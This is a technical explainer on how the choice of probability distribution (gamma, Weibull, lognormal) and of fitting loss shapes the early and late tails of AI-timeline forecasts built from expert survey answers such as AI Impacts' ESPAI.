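# How the choice of probability distribution shapes the tails of AI forecasts

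## How a few survey answers become a forecast curve

AI timeline forecasts estimate when artificial intelligence will reach some stated level of ability, such as doing all the work that people now do. Forecasters make them by extrapolating trends in computing power, reading prices on prediction markets, or surveying the people who build the technology. Surveys of AI experts go back to at least 2009. They usually produce a rising curve that gives the probability that AI will have reached the stated level by each future date, plus a headline year in which the curve crosses 50%. The summary of *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, gives only two such years from the latest large survey, 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labor.

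Each expert typically gave only three numbers. An analyst then picked a formula for a smooth curve, adjusted it to run close to one expert's three answers, did the same for every other expert, and merged the curves into one. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, splits this work into two steps, fitting and aggregating, and points out that both call for judgment. The judgment matters most at the ends of the curve. If nobody asked the experts about the next two years, or about 2150, the probability at those dates comes from the formula and the rule for merging the curves.

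### The Expert Survey on Progress in AI

The longest-running survey of this sort is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, ran it in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. For the 2023 round, the team looked up everyone who had published at six leading AI venues in 2022 and found 20,066 email addresses, of which 18,459 worked. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), 2,778 people answered at least one question, a response rate of 15%. Respondents could claim $50.

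AI Impacts assigned questions at random so that a short survey could cover many topics. Few participants saw the same set of questions, and each question got far fewer than 2,778 answers. Little of that gap comes from people skipping questions, since an average of 96% of those who saw a question answered it, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods.

Two of the questions concern AI that matches people across the board:

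- *High-level machine intelligence* (HLMI) exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. 1,714 people gave forecasts for it.
- *Full automation of labor* (FAOL) exists when, for every occupation, someone could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers. 774 people gave forecasts for it.

Both definitions concern what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it, and both exclude work in which being human is itself the point, such as sitting on a jury. The forecasts put the two dates about seventy years apart, though one might expect them to be close because an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the full account of the 2022 and 2023 rounds, published in October 2025, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues call this gap surprising. They do not claim to know the cause,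 but they list some differences between the questions. Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The FAOL question followed questions about particular jobs (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson, AI researcher) and a request to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated.

For each milestone, half the respondents got a *fixed-years question*, which asked how likely the milestone was to be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. (For HLMI the last date was 40 years.) The other half got a *fixed-probabilities question*, which asked how many years it would take for the chance to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. Each person kept one format for the whole survey, to limit confusion. Either way, a respondent gave three pairs of a number of years and a probability, each called an *elicited point*. For example, answering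 "15%" for 10 years gives the point (10 years, 15%), and answering "30 years" for 50% gives the point (30 years, 50%). Fixed-years questions have produced later forecasts in every round that Grace and colleagues report, although in principle the format should make no difference to a person's beliefs.

*Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports the results of AI Impacts' 2024 survey, and its subtitle sums up the answers as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". The respondents had again published at top AI venues. The sample was much smaller than the 2,778 of 2023, although AI Impacts' website describes it as the largest at the time. For the 2023 survey, AI Impacts offers the anonymized answers and a reanalysis with open-source code, so anyone can refit the curves and see what changes.

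### Three numbers to work with

In 2023 the median answers to the fixed-probabilities question about HLMI were 5 years for a 10% chance, 20 years for 50%, and 50 years for 90%. Counted from the autumn of 2023, that means 2028, 2043 and 2073.

These are medians of three separate questions, and quite possibly no respondent gave all three. Suppose three respondents answered 2, 10 and 50 years; 5, 40 and 100 years; and 15, 20 and 30 years. The medians are 5, 20 and 50 years, and each comes from a different person. The third respondent is far surer about the timing than the medians suggest, and the second expects a much longer wait. A curve fitted to 5, 20 and 50 years is therefore useful for seeing how fitting behaves on realistic numbers, but it can't replace fitting each person's answers.

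### The vocabulary of a forecast curve

In this example, we treat the triple as one imaginary person's view, and t is the number of years since the survey.

The *cumulative distribution function* (CDF), F(t), gives the probability that the milestone has arrived by time t. Here F(5) = 10%, F(20) = 50% and F(50) = 90%. A CDF never falls, because a milestone that has arrived by year 20 has also arrived by year 21. The *survival function*, S(t) = 1 − F(t), gives the probability that the milestone has not arrived by time t, so S(50) = 10%.

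A *quantile* is the time at which the same curve reaches a given probability. The 10% quantile is 5 years, and the 50% quantile, or median, is 20 years. Respondents give quantiles when they answer a fixed-probabilities question and values of the CDF when they answer a fixed-years question.

*Odds* are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not, F/(1 − F). A 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9, an even chance is 1 to 1, and a 90% chance is 9 to 1. The same change in probability changes the odds by a larger proportion near 0% or 100% than near 50%. Moving from 1% to 2% roughly doubles the odds, while moving from 50% to 51% raises them by only about 4%.

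The *density*, f(t), is the slope of the CDF, or how much probability falls in each year. The CDF rises 40 percentage points between year 5 and year 20, an average density of about 2.7 points a year. It rises another 40 points between year 20 and year 50, an average of about 1.3 points a year.

The *hazard rate* at time t is the chance per year that the milestone arrives then, given that it has not arrived yet. It equals h(t) = f(t)/S(t), the density divided by the probability that the milestone has not arrived by time t. The average hazard between dates a and b is ln(S(a)/S(b))/(b − a), where ln is the natural logarithm. Between years 20 and 50 that is ln(0.5/0.1)/30, or about 0.054 a year, roughly a one-in-twenty chance in each year of waiting.

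| Years after the survey | F(t) | S(t) | Odds | Average density since the previous row | Average hazard since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% | 0 | | |
| 5 | 10% | 90% | 1 to 9 | 2.0 points a year | 0.021 a year |
| 20 | 50% | 50% | 1 to 1 | 2.7 points a year | 0.039 a year |
| 50 | 90% | 10% | 9 to 1 | 1.3 points a year | 0.054 a year |

In the last two columns, the density falls by half after year 20 while the hazard keeps rising. The density is low in later years mainly because the milestone has probably already arrived. If it has not, the imaginary forecaster thinks it more likely to arrive in any given year than before. The three answers don't determine whether the hazard keeps rising after year 50, levels off or drops, so that depends on the formula chosen for the curve.

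The *early tail* is the part of a curve before the first elicited point, and the *late tail* is the part after the last. For the triple, the early tail covers the first 5 years and the late tail covers everything after year 50.

### From many curves to one year

AI Impacts fits a gamma curve, a standard smooth curve defined by two numbers, to each person's three answers. It then averages the curves date by date. If one person's curve is at 40% for 2035 and another's is at 10%, the combined curve is at 25%. It averages all 1,714 curves this way, pooling both question formats.

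For HLMI, the combined 2023 curve reaches 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047. The 50% date in the median triple is 2043, four years earlier. The two methods include different respondents (the triple leaves out everyone who got the fixed-years question) and average different things, so their results need not match exactly.

Grace and colleagues draw a confidence band around the combined curve, and the 2023 band is narrower than the 2022 one. They explain that the larger sample gives a more precise estimate of the average respondent's view, and that individual forecasts had not converged. The individual curves still span a very wide range. A larger sample also doesn't add direct information about the tails, since even ten thousand more people answering about 10, 20 and 40 years would not be answering about year 2.

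### Between the answers and beyond them

*Interpolation* means reading a curve between elicited points, and *extrapolation* means reading it outside them. On the triple, the probability of HLMI by year 30 is an interpolation. It must lie between F(20) = 50% and F(50) = 90%, and assuming a smooth curve without odd kinks narrows the range further. The probability by year 2 or year 100 is an extrapolation.

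The survey answers impose some limits even in the tails. Because the CDF never falls, the probability cannot exceed 10% by year 2 or be less than 90% by year 100. In percentage points, these ranges are narrower than in the middle, where the same rule allows anything from 50% to 90% at year 30. But people mostly use tail probabilities as ratios or as dates, which the answers constrain much less. A 0.1% chance by year 2 and an 8% chance by year 2 both agree with the triple, though one is eighty times the other. The year in which the chance reaches 99% could be 51 or 5,000.

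The question format affects how much of the forecast lies in the tails. A fixed-probabilities respondent always leaves 10% of the probability before the first answer and 10% after the last. A fixed-years respondent who gives HLMI a 10% chance within 10 years, 30% within 20 and 60% within 40 leaves 40% of the probability beyond the last date, without indicating how it is distributed. If a fixed-years respondent thinks HLMI is very distant and gives three small probabilities, the formula determines nearly the entire forecast.

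The published figures also depend on the tails of the fitted curves. One example is the 10% chance of HLMI by 2027, four years after the survey. The fixed-years half of the sample gave no answer for any date before 2033. In the fixed-probabilities half, the median answer for a 10% chance was 5 years, so at least half of that group put their first point in 2028 or later. For about three quarters of all respondents or more, the value for 2027 therefore came from the early tail of a fitted curve. The FAOL median depends partly on the late tail. It falls in 2116, 93 years after the survey, but the fixed-years question stopped at 50 years, so for those respondents the combined curve at 2116 rests on extrapolation across more than four decades. The HLMI median of 2047 is better supported by the answers, because it lies within the span of dates that the fixed-years question covered and close to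 the typical 50% answer in the other format.

Several practical decisions depend on the tails. A government deciding whether to have emergency measures ready within two years needs the probability that HLMI arrives by year 2. If the harm would be large, it matters whether that probability is 0.5% or 5%, because the expected loss is ten times greater at 5%. Someone planning a pension system or a power station may care about the chance that HLMI still doesn't exist in 80 years, which is the survival function at year 80, far into the late tail.

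The choice of curve also matters when updating an old forecast. Suppose three years have passed without HLMI, and a reader of the triple wants the chance that it arrives by year 5. That chance is (F(5) − F(3))/S(3), and F(3) lies in the early tail, where two curves that pass through all three answers can still differ. If the fitted curve puts F(3) at 1%, the updated chance is about 9%. If it puts F(3) at 8%, the updated chance is about 2%.

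The mean waiting time is even more sensitive. It equals the total area under the survival function, so a small probability of a very long wait can account for most of it. In the triple, 10% of the probability lies beyond year 50. If the average wait in those cases is 80 years, they contribute 8 years to the mean; if it is 300 years, they contribute 30. The median is 20 years either way.

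## Fitting a curve to three answers

In the 2023 ESPAI, 196 people gave probabilities that fell as the years increased. A CDF can't decrease, so Grace and colleagues removed those answers before fitting any curves. Some people entered a calendar year such as 2033 where the form asked for a number of years, so the team subtracted 2023. They then used a computer to find the gamma curve closest to each person's three points.

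A gamma curve usually can't pass through all three answers, so finding the closest curve requires a definition of "closest." The choice of definition matters most for the answers next to the tails.

### Two adjustable numbers

A gamma curve has two adjustable numbers, a shape k and a scale θ. Its density at time t is proportional to t^(k−1) · e^(−t/θ). Changing θ stretches the whole curve along the time axis, so doubling θ doubles every quantile. Changing k changes the ratios between quantiles. With k = 1, the 50% date is 6.6 times as far off as the 10% date, and with k = 2 it is 3.2 times as far off. Weibull and lognormal curves also have two adjustable numbers, so all three are called *two-parameter families*.

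A curve with two parameters can match two answers exactly. In the median triple, the 10%, 50% and 90% dates are 5, 20 and 50 years. The 50% date is four times the 10% date, and a gamma curve needs a shape of about 1.5 to give that ratio. A scale of about 17 years then puts the two dates at 5 and 20. This curve gives 89% at year 50, close to the answer of 90%. A Weibull curve through the same two points gives 91%, and a lognormal curve gives 80%.

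With only two answers, the data can't favour one of these families over another. Oakley's SHELF software fits curves to expert judgments. Its manual, *Tools to Support the Sheffield Elicitation Framework*, explains that one function reports no "best fitting" curve because it works from only two probabilities.

Adding a third parameter doesn't guarantee an exact fit to three answers. Adamczewski tried the three-parameter generalised gamma family extensively and concluded that it can't match every possible set of three answers, though he has no proof and asks readers for one. Some other curves pass through every answer by construction, but the published ESPAI results use the ordinary gamma.

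### Sharing out the error

If the curve has to miss somewhere, the analyst needs a rule for how much each miss counts. Statisticians call such a rule a *loss function*. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, the report on the first ESPAI round, used least squares, and the later rounds kept it. Write p for the probability in a person's answer and q for the curve's probability at the same date. The loss adds up three squared differences:

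squared-error loss = Σ (p − q)²

The computer starts from a guess at k and θ, calculates the total, and keeps adjusting the two numbers until no small change lowers the total. *A Least-Squares Approach to Sample-Based Prior Elicitation* (Pitcan, 2026) reports that people who fit curves to expert judgments have largely settled on this method, least squares applied to the CDF.

This fitting method goes wrong if, for example, somebody answers 5, 20 and 150 years. This person agrees with the median triple about the near future but thinks there is a real chance of a very long wait. The gamma curve with the smallest squared error gives 10% by year 5, 50% by year 20 and 99.95% by year 150. It reaches 90% around year 53, almost a century before the date the person gave. The answers 5, 20 and 50 produce nearly the same curve, so the 150 has almost no influence.

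No curve can rise above 100%, so overshooting a 90% answer adds at most (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01 to the total squared error, the same as missing the 50% answer by ten percentage points. To come down to 90% at year 150, this gamma curve would have to miss the answers for years 5 and 20 by a wide margin, which would increase the total. Similarly, undershooting a 10% answer adds at most 0.01, because the curve can't fall below 0%. The 50% answer constrains the fit much more, because missing it can add as much as 0.25.

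The main alternative is the *log loss*, also known as cross-entropy:

log loss = −Σ [p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q)]

Each answer's term in the log loss is smallest when the curve's probability q equals the answer p. For any answer between 0% and 100%, the term grows without limit as q approaches 0% or 100%. If the answer is 90%, moving the curve from 90% to 99.95% at that point raises the log loss by about 0.44. If the answer is 50%, moving the curve from 50% to 60% raises it by about 0.02. The squared error is about 0.01 in both cases.

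Analysts can also measure a curve's error along the time axis. *Uncertainty representation for early phase clinical test evaluations* (2020) describes a medical example in which the team chose curves by the distance between the experts' quantiles and the curve's quantiles. For AI timelines, that would mean squaring differences in years.

| Rule for choosing the gamma curve | By year 5 | By year 20 | By year 150 | Curve reaches 90% |
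|---|---|---|---|---|
| (The person's own answers) | 10% | 50% | 90% | year 150 |
| Squared error in probability | 10% | 50% | 99.95% | about year 53 |
| Log loss | 16% | 39% | 92% | about year 130 |
| Squared error in years | 29% | 50% | 90% | about year 150 |

All three curves are gammas fitted to the same answers. Squared error in years gives the most weight to the largest number, so that curve matches the 150-year answer but nearly triples the chance of arrival by year 5. Log loss spreads the error around. Its fit is still poor, with 39% where the answer was 50%, but none of its three misses changes the odds by as much as a factor of two. Squared error in probability changes the odds at year 150 by a factor of more than 200.

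Adamczewski calls the log loss the appropriate rule for CDF data. He treats each answer as a small forecast, with probability p that the milestone has arrived by the date and 1 − p that it hasn't. The log loss then differs only by a constant from the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. He offers this only as an intuitive motivation, which seems right because the three forecasts overlap. A milestone that arrives by year 5 has also arrived by years 20 and 150. The stronger argument for the log loss is practical, since it substantially penalizes a curve that turns "probably" into "certainly".

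### The poor fits in the 2023 data

In a reanalysis that AI Impacts published in December 2024, Adamczewski checked how well the 2023 gamma curves matched people's answers. He ranked the fits and plotted nine examples from the worse half. The median fit was acceptable. When a curve fit poorly, it ran close to two of the person's three points and far from the third, although a compromise was possible. The distant point was always the 10% or the 90% one, as the arithmetic above predicts.

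In one of Adamczewski's examples, the respondent thought the milestone was 90% likely within 150 years, but the fitted curve put it at 99.98%. The curve cut the chance of a longer wait from one in ten to about one in several thousand. This is a change of about ten percentage points, but it multiplies the odds by 777, from 9 to 1 to roughly 7,000 to 1. Adamczewski notes that the same multiple would turn an even chance into more than 99.8%. Another example, at the 84th percentile of the ranking, has a 13-fold error in the odds at the 10% answer.

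He informally estimated from a plot that squared error gave extremely poor fits for more than 15% of the data, and judged that most of the remaining fits were close to what log loss would have given. He also ranked the example fits by log loss, the measure he prefers, so the ones ranked worst are the failures that squared error barely registers. Still, a 777-fold change in odds is a failure for anyone who cares about the late tail, whichever measure is used to find it. Changing the loss function hardly moved the combined curve for all respondents, so the poor fits mostly affect individual forecasts.

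Adamczewski's more basic complaint is that nobody had justified using the gamma family. Overriding people's answers can make sense if there is a strong theoretical reason to expect a certain shape. For example, it is reasonable to impose a normal curve on a quantity that is the sum of many small independent contributions. He knows of no comparable argument for AI timelines.

### Standard practice in expert elicitation

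Practitioners of *expert elicitation*, the field of turning expert opinion into probability distributions, also fit two-parameter curves to three answers by least squares. Their procedure differs from ESPAI's in the steps before and after the fit.

The Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF) is a widely used protocol with free software. A trained facilitator works with a group of about four to eight experts (O'Hagan, 2019, *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*). Each expert first gives a range outside which the true value would be very surprising, then a median, then usually the two quartiles (the 25% and 75% points). After a discussion, the group agrees on a single set of judgments, and the software fits curves to them.

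The fitting code, *R/fitdist.R*, handles up to ten families, including the normal, gamma, lognormal and beta, and labels the one with the smallest sum of squared errors "best fitting". According to a comment in the code, the best-fitting family with only three judgments is likely to be the skew-normal, because it has three parameters and most of the others have two. The label therefore partly reflects how flexible a family is.

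Squared error does less harm in SHELF than in ESPAI because SHELF asks for quartiles. Overshooting a 75% answer can add up to 0.0625 to the error, about six times the maximum for a 90% answer, so the fit is penalized more for ignoring an outer point. However, quartiles leave half of the probability outside the elicited points, while ESPAI's fixed-probabilities question leaves only a fifth.

After the fit, the facilitator shows the experts what the curve implies and asks whether they agree. The software reports the fitted probabilities next to the elicited ones, along with quantiles the experts didn't give, such as the 5% and 95% points. If the experts object, they can change their answers or try another family. O'Hagan describes a 2014 workshop for the UK Department of Health, where five experts estimated how much the rate of long-term illness among people over 85 would change by 2035. The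 facilitator first fitted a Student-t curve, which is symmetric. The experts rejected it because their judgments were lopsided, and settled on a lognormal curve shifted to start at −2%. The facilitator pointed out that this curve gave zero probability to a fall of more than 2%. The experts accepted it, although they knew that limit was a little too strict.

In *Quantile-Parameterized Distributions for Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, Perepolkin, Lindström and Sahlin (2025) say that analysts often choose whichever distribution family is mathematically convenient or available in their software. Under the standard protocols, though, analysts are supposed to check the choice with the expert.

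ESPAI respondents typed numbers into text fields and never saw the curves that analysts later fitted to their answers. The person who said 90% by 150 years had no chance to say that 99.98% was wrong. A survey of 2,778 people can't give each of them a long session with a facilitator, but a web page can show them a fitted curve. MATCH's *Uncertainty Elicitation Tool*, built on SHELF, takes an expert's answers in a browser, fits six families of distributions and displays percentiles of the result as feedback.

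### Good fits and the tails

A curve that fits all three answers exactly can still be wrong elsewhere. Gosling (2008), in *On the elicitation of continuous, symmetric, unimodal distributions*, gives the example of an imaginary expert who gives a median of 0 and quartiles of −0.6745 and 0.6745. A normal curve, a Student-t curve with 5 degrees of freedom and a Cauchy curve, which has very heavy tails, all pass exactly through these points. Yet the chance of a value below −3 is 0.13% on the normal curve, 1.2% on the Student-t and 7% on the Cauchy. The squared error is zero for all three, so it can't be used to choose between them.

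The worked example in the guide to SHELF shows the same thing with realistic numbers. Two experts agree on a median of 30% and quartiles of 25% and 40% for a candidate's share of the vote. The lognormal and log-Student-t curves differ by no more than 0.3 percentage points at these three points. But the candidate has a 5% chance of getting more than 55.3% of the vote under the lognormal, and more than 64.1% under the log-Student-t. The guide suggests that a beta curve might be preferable to the best-fitting one because a vote share has to lie between 0% and 100%.

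The results are similar for the median AI triple of 5, 20 and 50 years. The least-squares gamma and Weibull curves each come within one percentage point of all three answers. The Weibull's total squared error is about a third of the gamma's, so software that ranked the two would choose the Weibull because of differences of about half a percentage point. The lognormal fits worse, giving about 7%, 53% and 87%. Whether this rules it out depends on how precise the answers are. Gosling notes that analysts often expect experts to be accurate only to about 5 percentage points, and by that standard all three families fit. ESPAI answers are mostly round numbers, and somebody who says "20 years" would probably not defend it against 18.

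Asking more questions gives only limited help. Gosling gives his expert two further answers, at the 10% and 90% points, and allows for some imprecision in all five. He finds that almost any symmetric curve with a single peak still fits. Asking about the far tails is also difficult because people are vague about small probabilities. O'Hagan asked participants in one of his courses to imagine driving a customer to Heathrow Airport, a trip that usually takes 33 minutes. He first asked some for a time they were 95% sure of beating, and others for a time they were "almost sure" of beating. The first answers averaged about 90 minutes in both groups. This was a single small sample, but it suggests that people asked for a 99% date would give much the same answer as people asked for a 95% date, and that a curve fitted to such an answer would be imprecise too.

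## What gamma, Weibull and lognormal curves imply beyond the answers

Gamma, Weibull and lognormal curves with the same 10% and 90% dates can still differ more than tenfold in the probability that a milestone arrives within a year. This is because their formulas differ in how quickly probability shrinks toward time zero and how quickly the chance of a very long wait falls. Both differences show up in the hazard rate.

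### Formulas and hazards

With its constant filled in, the gamma density is

f(t) = t^(k−1) · e^(−t/θ) / (Γ(k) · θ^k)

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions (for whole numbers, Γ(k+1) = k!). The CDF is the area under the density from 0 to t. It usually has no simple formula, so software computes it numerically. For small t, though, the exponential factor is close to 1, and the area is roughly

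F(t) ≈ (t/θ)^k / Γ(k+1)

Under a gamma distribution, the probability that the event has happened grows at first roughly as a power of time. With k = 1.5, halving the time cuts that probability to about a third. At late times the exponential factor dominates, so the chance that the event still hasn't happened shrinks by nearly the same fraction every year. If k is above 1, the hazard climbs from zero and levels off at 1/θ. NIST's *Gamma*, a page in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's statistics handbook, gives an example with k = 2 and θ = 30 months. After 24 months the hazard is 0.0148 a month, less than half of its limit of 1/30, or 0.033.

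The Weibull family also has a shape k and a scale, here written λ. Its CDF is short enough for a pocket calculator:

F(t) = 1 − e^(−(t/λ)^k)

For small t, the Weibull cumulative probability is about (t/λ)^k, a power of time, as with the gamma curve. The hazard is (k/λ) · (t/λ)^(k−1), so it is proportional to t^(k−1). When k is above 1, the hazard rises without limit and the late tail is thinner than an exponential one. When k = 1, the hazard is constant, and both the Weibull and gamma curves become exponential. When k is below 1, the hazard starts infinitely high and falls.

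A waiting time is lognormal if its natural logarithm follows a normal, bell-shaped curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ:

F(t) = Φ((ln t − μ)/σ)

Under a lognormal curve, the probability that the event has happened by time t is Φ((ln t − μ)/σ), where Φ is the standard normal CDF. As t approaches zero, this probability shrinks faster than any power of t, and each halving of t cuts it by a larger factor than the last. The late tail is heavier than that of any exponential. The hazard starts at zero, rises to a single peak, and then falls back toward zero.

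### Three curves through the same two answers

Each curve can be fitted exactly to two of the median answers, 10% by year 5 and 90% by year 50, leaving the third, 20 years, to check the fit.

For the Weibull, the two conditions are (5/λ)^k = −ln 0.9 = 0.1054 and (50/λ)^k = −ln 0.1 = 2.3026. Dividing the second by the first gives 10^k = 21.85, so k = 1.34 and λ = 26.8 years. For the lognormal, the 10% and 90% points of a standard normal curve lie 1.2816 on either side of zero. The mean μ is halfway between ln 5 and ln 50, at 2.76, and σ = (ln 50 − ln 5)/(2 × 1.2816) = 0.898. The gamma needs a numerical search, which gives a shape of 1.57 and a scale of 15.4 years.

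| | Gamma | Weibull | Lognormal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 6 months | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.006% |
| Within 1 year | 0.9% | 1.2% | 0.11% |
| Within 2 years | 2.7% | 3.0% | 1.1% |
| Within 5 years | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Median | 19.4 years | 20.4 years | 15.8 years |
| Within 50 years | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Beyond 100 years | 0.5% | 0.3% | 2.0% |
| Beyond 200 years | about 1 in 80,000 | about 1 in 2.5 million | about 1 in 420 |

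In the early tail, the gamma and Weibull give similar probabilities, and the lognormal gives much lower ones. The gap widens at shorter times. The Weibull probability is about 3 times the lognormal one at two years, 11 times at one year, and 80 times at six months. But the lognormal gives the largest chance of waiting more than 200 years, about 6,000 times the Weibull's.

Engineers who test products face the same problem. They often heat parts to make them fail sooner, then work back to normal conditions. In one example in *Assessing Product Reliability*, a chapter of NIST's handbook, raising the temperature from 25°C to 125°C speeds up failure 133-fold, so about four weeks in the oven correspond to ten years of ordinary use. Possibly no part in the test will have failed by then. Lognormal and Weibull curves often fit the test data equally well, but the chapter warns that their predictions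 for ordinary use may differ "by orders of magnitude". According to Minitab's help page *Uses of the lognormal distribution to model reliability data*, the lognormal predicts lower failure rates than the Weibull at early times, which matches the AI example.

These differences barely show in the mean waiting time, which is 24.3 years for the gamma, 24.6 for the Weibull and 23.7 for the lognormal. The lognormal's long late tail raises its mean, but its earlier median lowers it by about as much.

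### Why the median doesn't settle the tail

The Weibull best matches the leftover answer, a 50% chance of arrival by year 20. Its median is 20.4 years, and the gamma's is nearly as close at 19.4. The lognormal's median is only 15.8 years, and it implies a 60% chance of arrival by year 20. An analyst choosing one of these three curves for this person would have a reason to drop the lognormal.

A median near 20 years is little guide to a curve's probabilities at years 1 or 200. The gamma and Weibull medians are both close to 20 and only one year apart, yet their probabilities of a wait beyond 200 years differ by a factor of 30. A curve can also have a good median and a heavy tail. A curve that follows the Weibull up to year 50 and the lognormal after that still gives 10% by year 5 and 90% by year 50, and its median is still 20.4 years, but it leaves a 2% chance of a wait beyond 100 years. Its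 hazard drops suddenly at year 50, from 0.062 to 0.039 a year. That looks artificial, but none of the three answers rules it out.

The check is also fragile. If the same person had typed 15 for the 50% date, the lognormal would have had the best median by a wide margin. Choosing the family by its median would make the chance of waiting more than a century either 2% or 0.3%, depending on which of two round numbers the person typed.

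Adding a third parameter doesn't remove the problem. Rodríguez, in lecture slides on survival models, writes the generalised gamma family with an exponential factor e^(−(λt)^p), where p = 1 gives the ordinary gamma and another special case gives the Weibull. In the example, the gamma gives 51.5% at year 20 and the Weibull gives 49.1%, so some generalised gamma between them passes through all three answers. Its value of p lies between 1 and 1.34, so its late tail is thinner than an exponential. That thinness comes only from the formula, because the person gave no answer beyond year 50.

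### The hazard after a long wait

The three curves imply very different attitudes to delay.

| Hazard per year | Gamma | Weibull | Lognormal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 0.014 | 0.016 | 0.004 |
| Year 5 | 0.031 | 0.028 | 0.043 |
| Year 20 | 0.048 | 0.045 | 0.054 |
| Year 50 | 0.056 | 0.062 | 0.039 |
| Year 100 | 0.060 | 0.078 | 0.027 |
| Year 200 | 0.062 | 0.099 | 0.017 |

The gamma hazard approaches its ceiling of 1/15.4, or 0.065 a year, so from year 50 onward each further year of failure hardly changes the outlook. The Weibull hazard keeps climbing, so under this curve the chance of success in the next year is almost 10% after two centuries of failed attempts. The lognormal hazard peaks at 0.057 around year 12 or 13 and then declines, so a long run of failure becomes evidence that the milestone is hard.

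All three curves leave a 10% chance that the wait exceeds 50 years. If it does, the chance that it also exceeds 100 years is about 3% under the Weibull, 5% under the gamma and 20% under the lognormal. For somebody planning for a world without HLMI, the choice of distribution matters more than any refinement of the 90% answer.

The early tail also affects an updated forecast. If three years pass without the milestone, the chance of arrival by year 5 falls from 10% under all three curves to 5.4% under the gamma, 5.1% under the Weibull and 7.0% under the lognormal. The lognormal had put 3.2% on those three years, against 4.8% for the gamma and 5.2% for the Weibull, so more of its 10% remains for the next two.

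### A late answer changes the early tail

Each curve has only two adjustable numbers, so changing one end also changes the other. Suppose the person keeps 5 years as the 10% date but changes the 90% date from 50 years to 150. The chance of arrival within one year then rises from 1.2% to 2.4% under the fitted Weibull curve and from 0.1% to 0.6% under the lognormal.

Rodríguez writes the logarithm of the waiting time as α + σW, where α sets the centre, σ sets the spread, and W is a random error whose distribution depends on the family. Moving the 90% date later raises σ, which spreads the curve in both directions. So when a person moves that date to show that it may take much longer, the fitted curve also gives a higher probability that it happens almost at once.

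When the 90% date is more than about 22 times as far away as the 10% date, the Weibull and gamma curves through those two points have a shape below 1. Their hazard is then infinite at time zero and falls from there, so they make the milestone most likely on the day of the survey. A respondent who answers 2 years and 50 years, perhaps to express deep uncertainty, gets such a curve, though hardly anyone would accept the curve as their view. For such respondents the lognormal is the safer default near zero, because its hazard always starts at zero.

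### Processes that would produce each curve

NIST accepts three reasons for choosing a family: a theory of how the failure happens, past success with the same kind of failure, or a good fit to the data. HLMI will arrive at most once, so there is no past record, and three answers are too few to show which family fits best. That leaves theory. Adamczewski knew of no strong theoretical argument for any family, but engineers have a standard argument for each of gamma, Weibull and lognormal, and these are worth trying on AI.

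A gamma curve describes the total time taken by a series of random stages. If a machine has spare units that each take over when the previous one fails, and every unit has the same constant hazard, the total lifetime of n units follows a gamma curve with shape n. An AI milestone would fit this curve if it needed n breakthroughs in sequence, each arriving at random at the same steady rate. An early arrival requires all n stages to go fast, so the probability of arrival by an early time t is roughly proportional to t^n. If the milestone still hasn't arrived after a very long wait, probably only the last stage remains, so the hazard is close to the rate of a single stage.

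The gamma distribution is a reasonable picture for somebody who thinks AI lacks a few ideas, each of which builds on the last. The fitted shape of 1.57 doesn't suit this picture, because the number of missing ideas must be whole. A survey should ask such a person how many ideas are missing instead of inferring the number from dates. The assumption of equal, steady rates is also hard to defend in a field whose budgets and workforce keep changing. If one stage is much slower than the others, it controls the late tail, and a gamma with equal stages will make that tail too thin. NIST also remarks that the gamma is "not, however, widely used" for common kinds of failure in engineering.

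The Weibull curve describes the time to the first success among many independent attempts. For example, the insulating layer in a capacitor has many microscopic flaws, and the capacitor fails when the worst of them breaks down. NIST compares the flaws to a large field of evenly matched runners, whose winning times over many races tend to follow a Weibull curve. In AI, the runners would be laboratories or technical approaches, and HLMI would arrive when the first one succeeds.

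This argument requires many comparable, independent attempts, and NIST cautions that it fails if one or a few of them dominate. Frontier AI development seems not to meet these conditions. A small number of companies lead, and they buy similar chips, read the same papers and hire one another's staff, so a technical obstacle that stops one may well stop them all.

The argument that a race between many routes produces a Weibull early tail assumes that each route already has a power-law early tail. Suppose each route has probability c · t^k of succeeding by an early date t. The chance that none of the n routes has succeeded by then is (1 − c · t^k)^n, which is close to e^(−n·c·t^k), a Weibull survival function with the same k. NIST's claim that the limit is a Weibull for any waiting times bounded below by zero is too broad. If each route has a lognormal waiting time, its early probability shrinks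 faster than any power of t, and the waiting time of the fastest route does not converge to a Weibull as the number of routes grows.

The lognormal describes a product of many factors. NIST describes a model, which goes back to the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov, in which damage to a part grows by small random percentages of the damage already present. The logarithm of the damage is then a sum of many small random terms, so it is approximately normal, and the damage at any given time is approximately lognormal. NIST concludes that the time at which damage reaches a critical level is also approximately lognormal.

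AI capability seems to fit this story, because more capable systems help to build their successors. But growth that feeds on itself doesn't justify the lognormal's heavy tail, because a lognormal amount at a fixed time doesn't imply a lognormal time to reach a fixed amount. On a logarithmic scale, the amount grows by independent random steps until it crosses a threshold. NIST has a separate model for that situation, the Birnbaum–Saunders curve, which engineers use for cracks that grow a little with each cycle of stress. Its late tail is roughly exponential. Fitted through the same two answers, it has the same 15.8-year median as the lognormal, but it gives a 1.3% chance of a wait beyond 100 years, against the lognormal's 2.0%, and about a 1 in 3,600 chance of a wait beyond 200 years, against 1 in 420.

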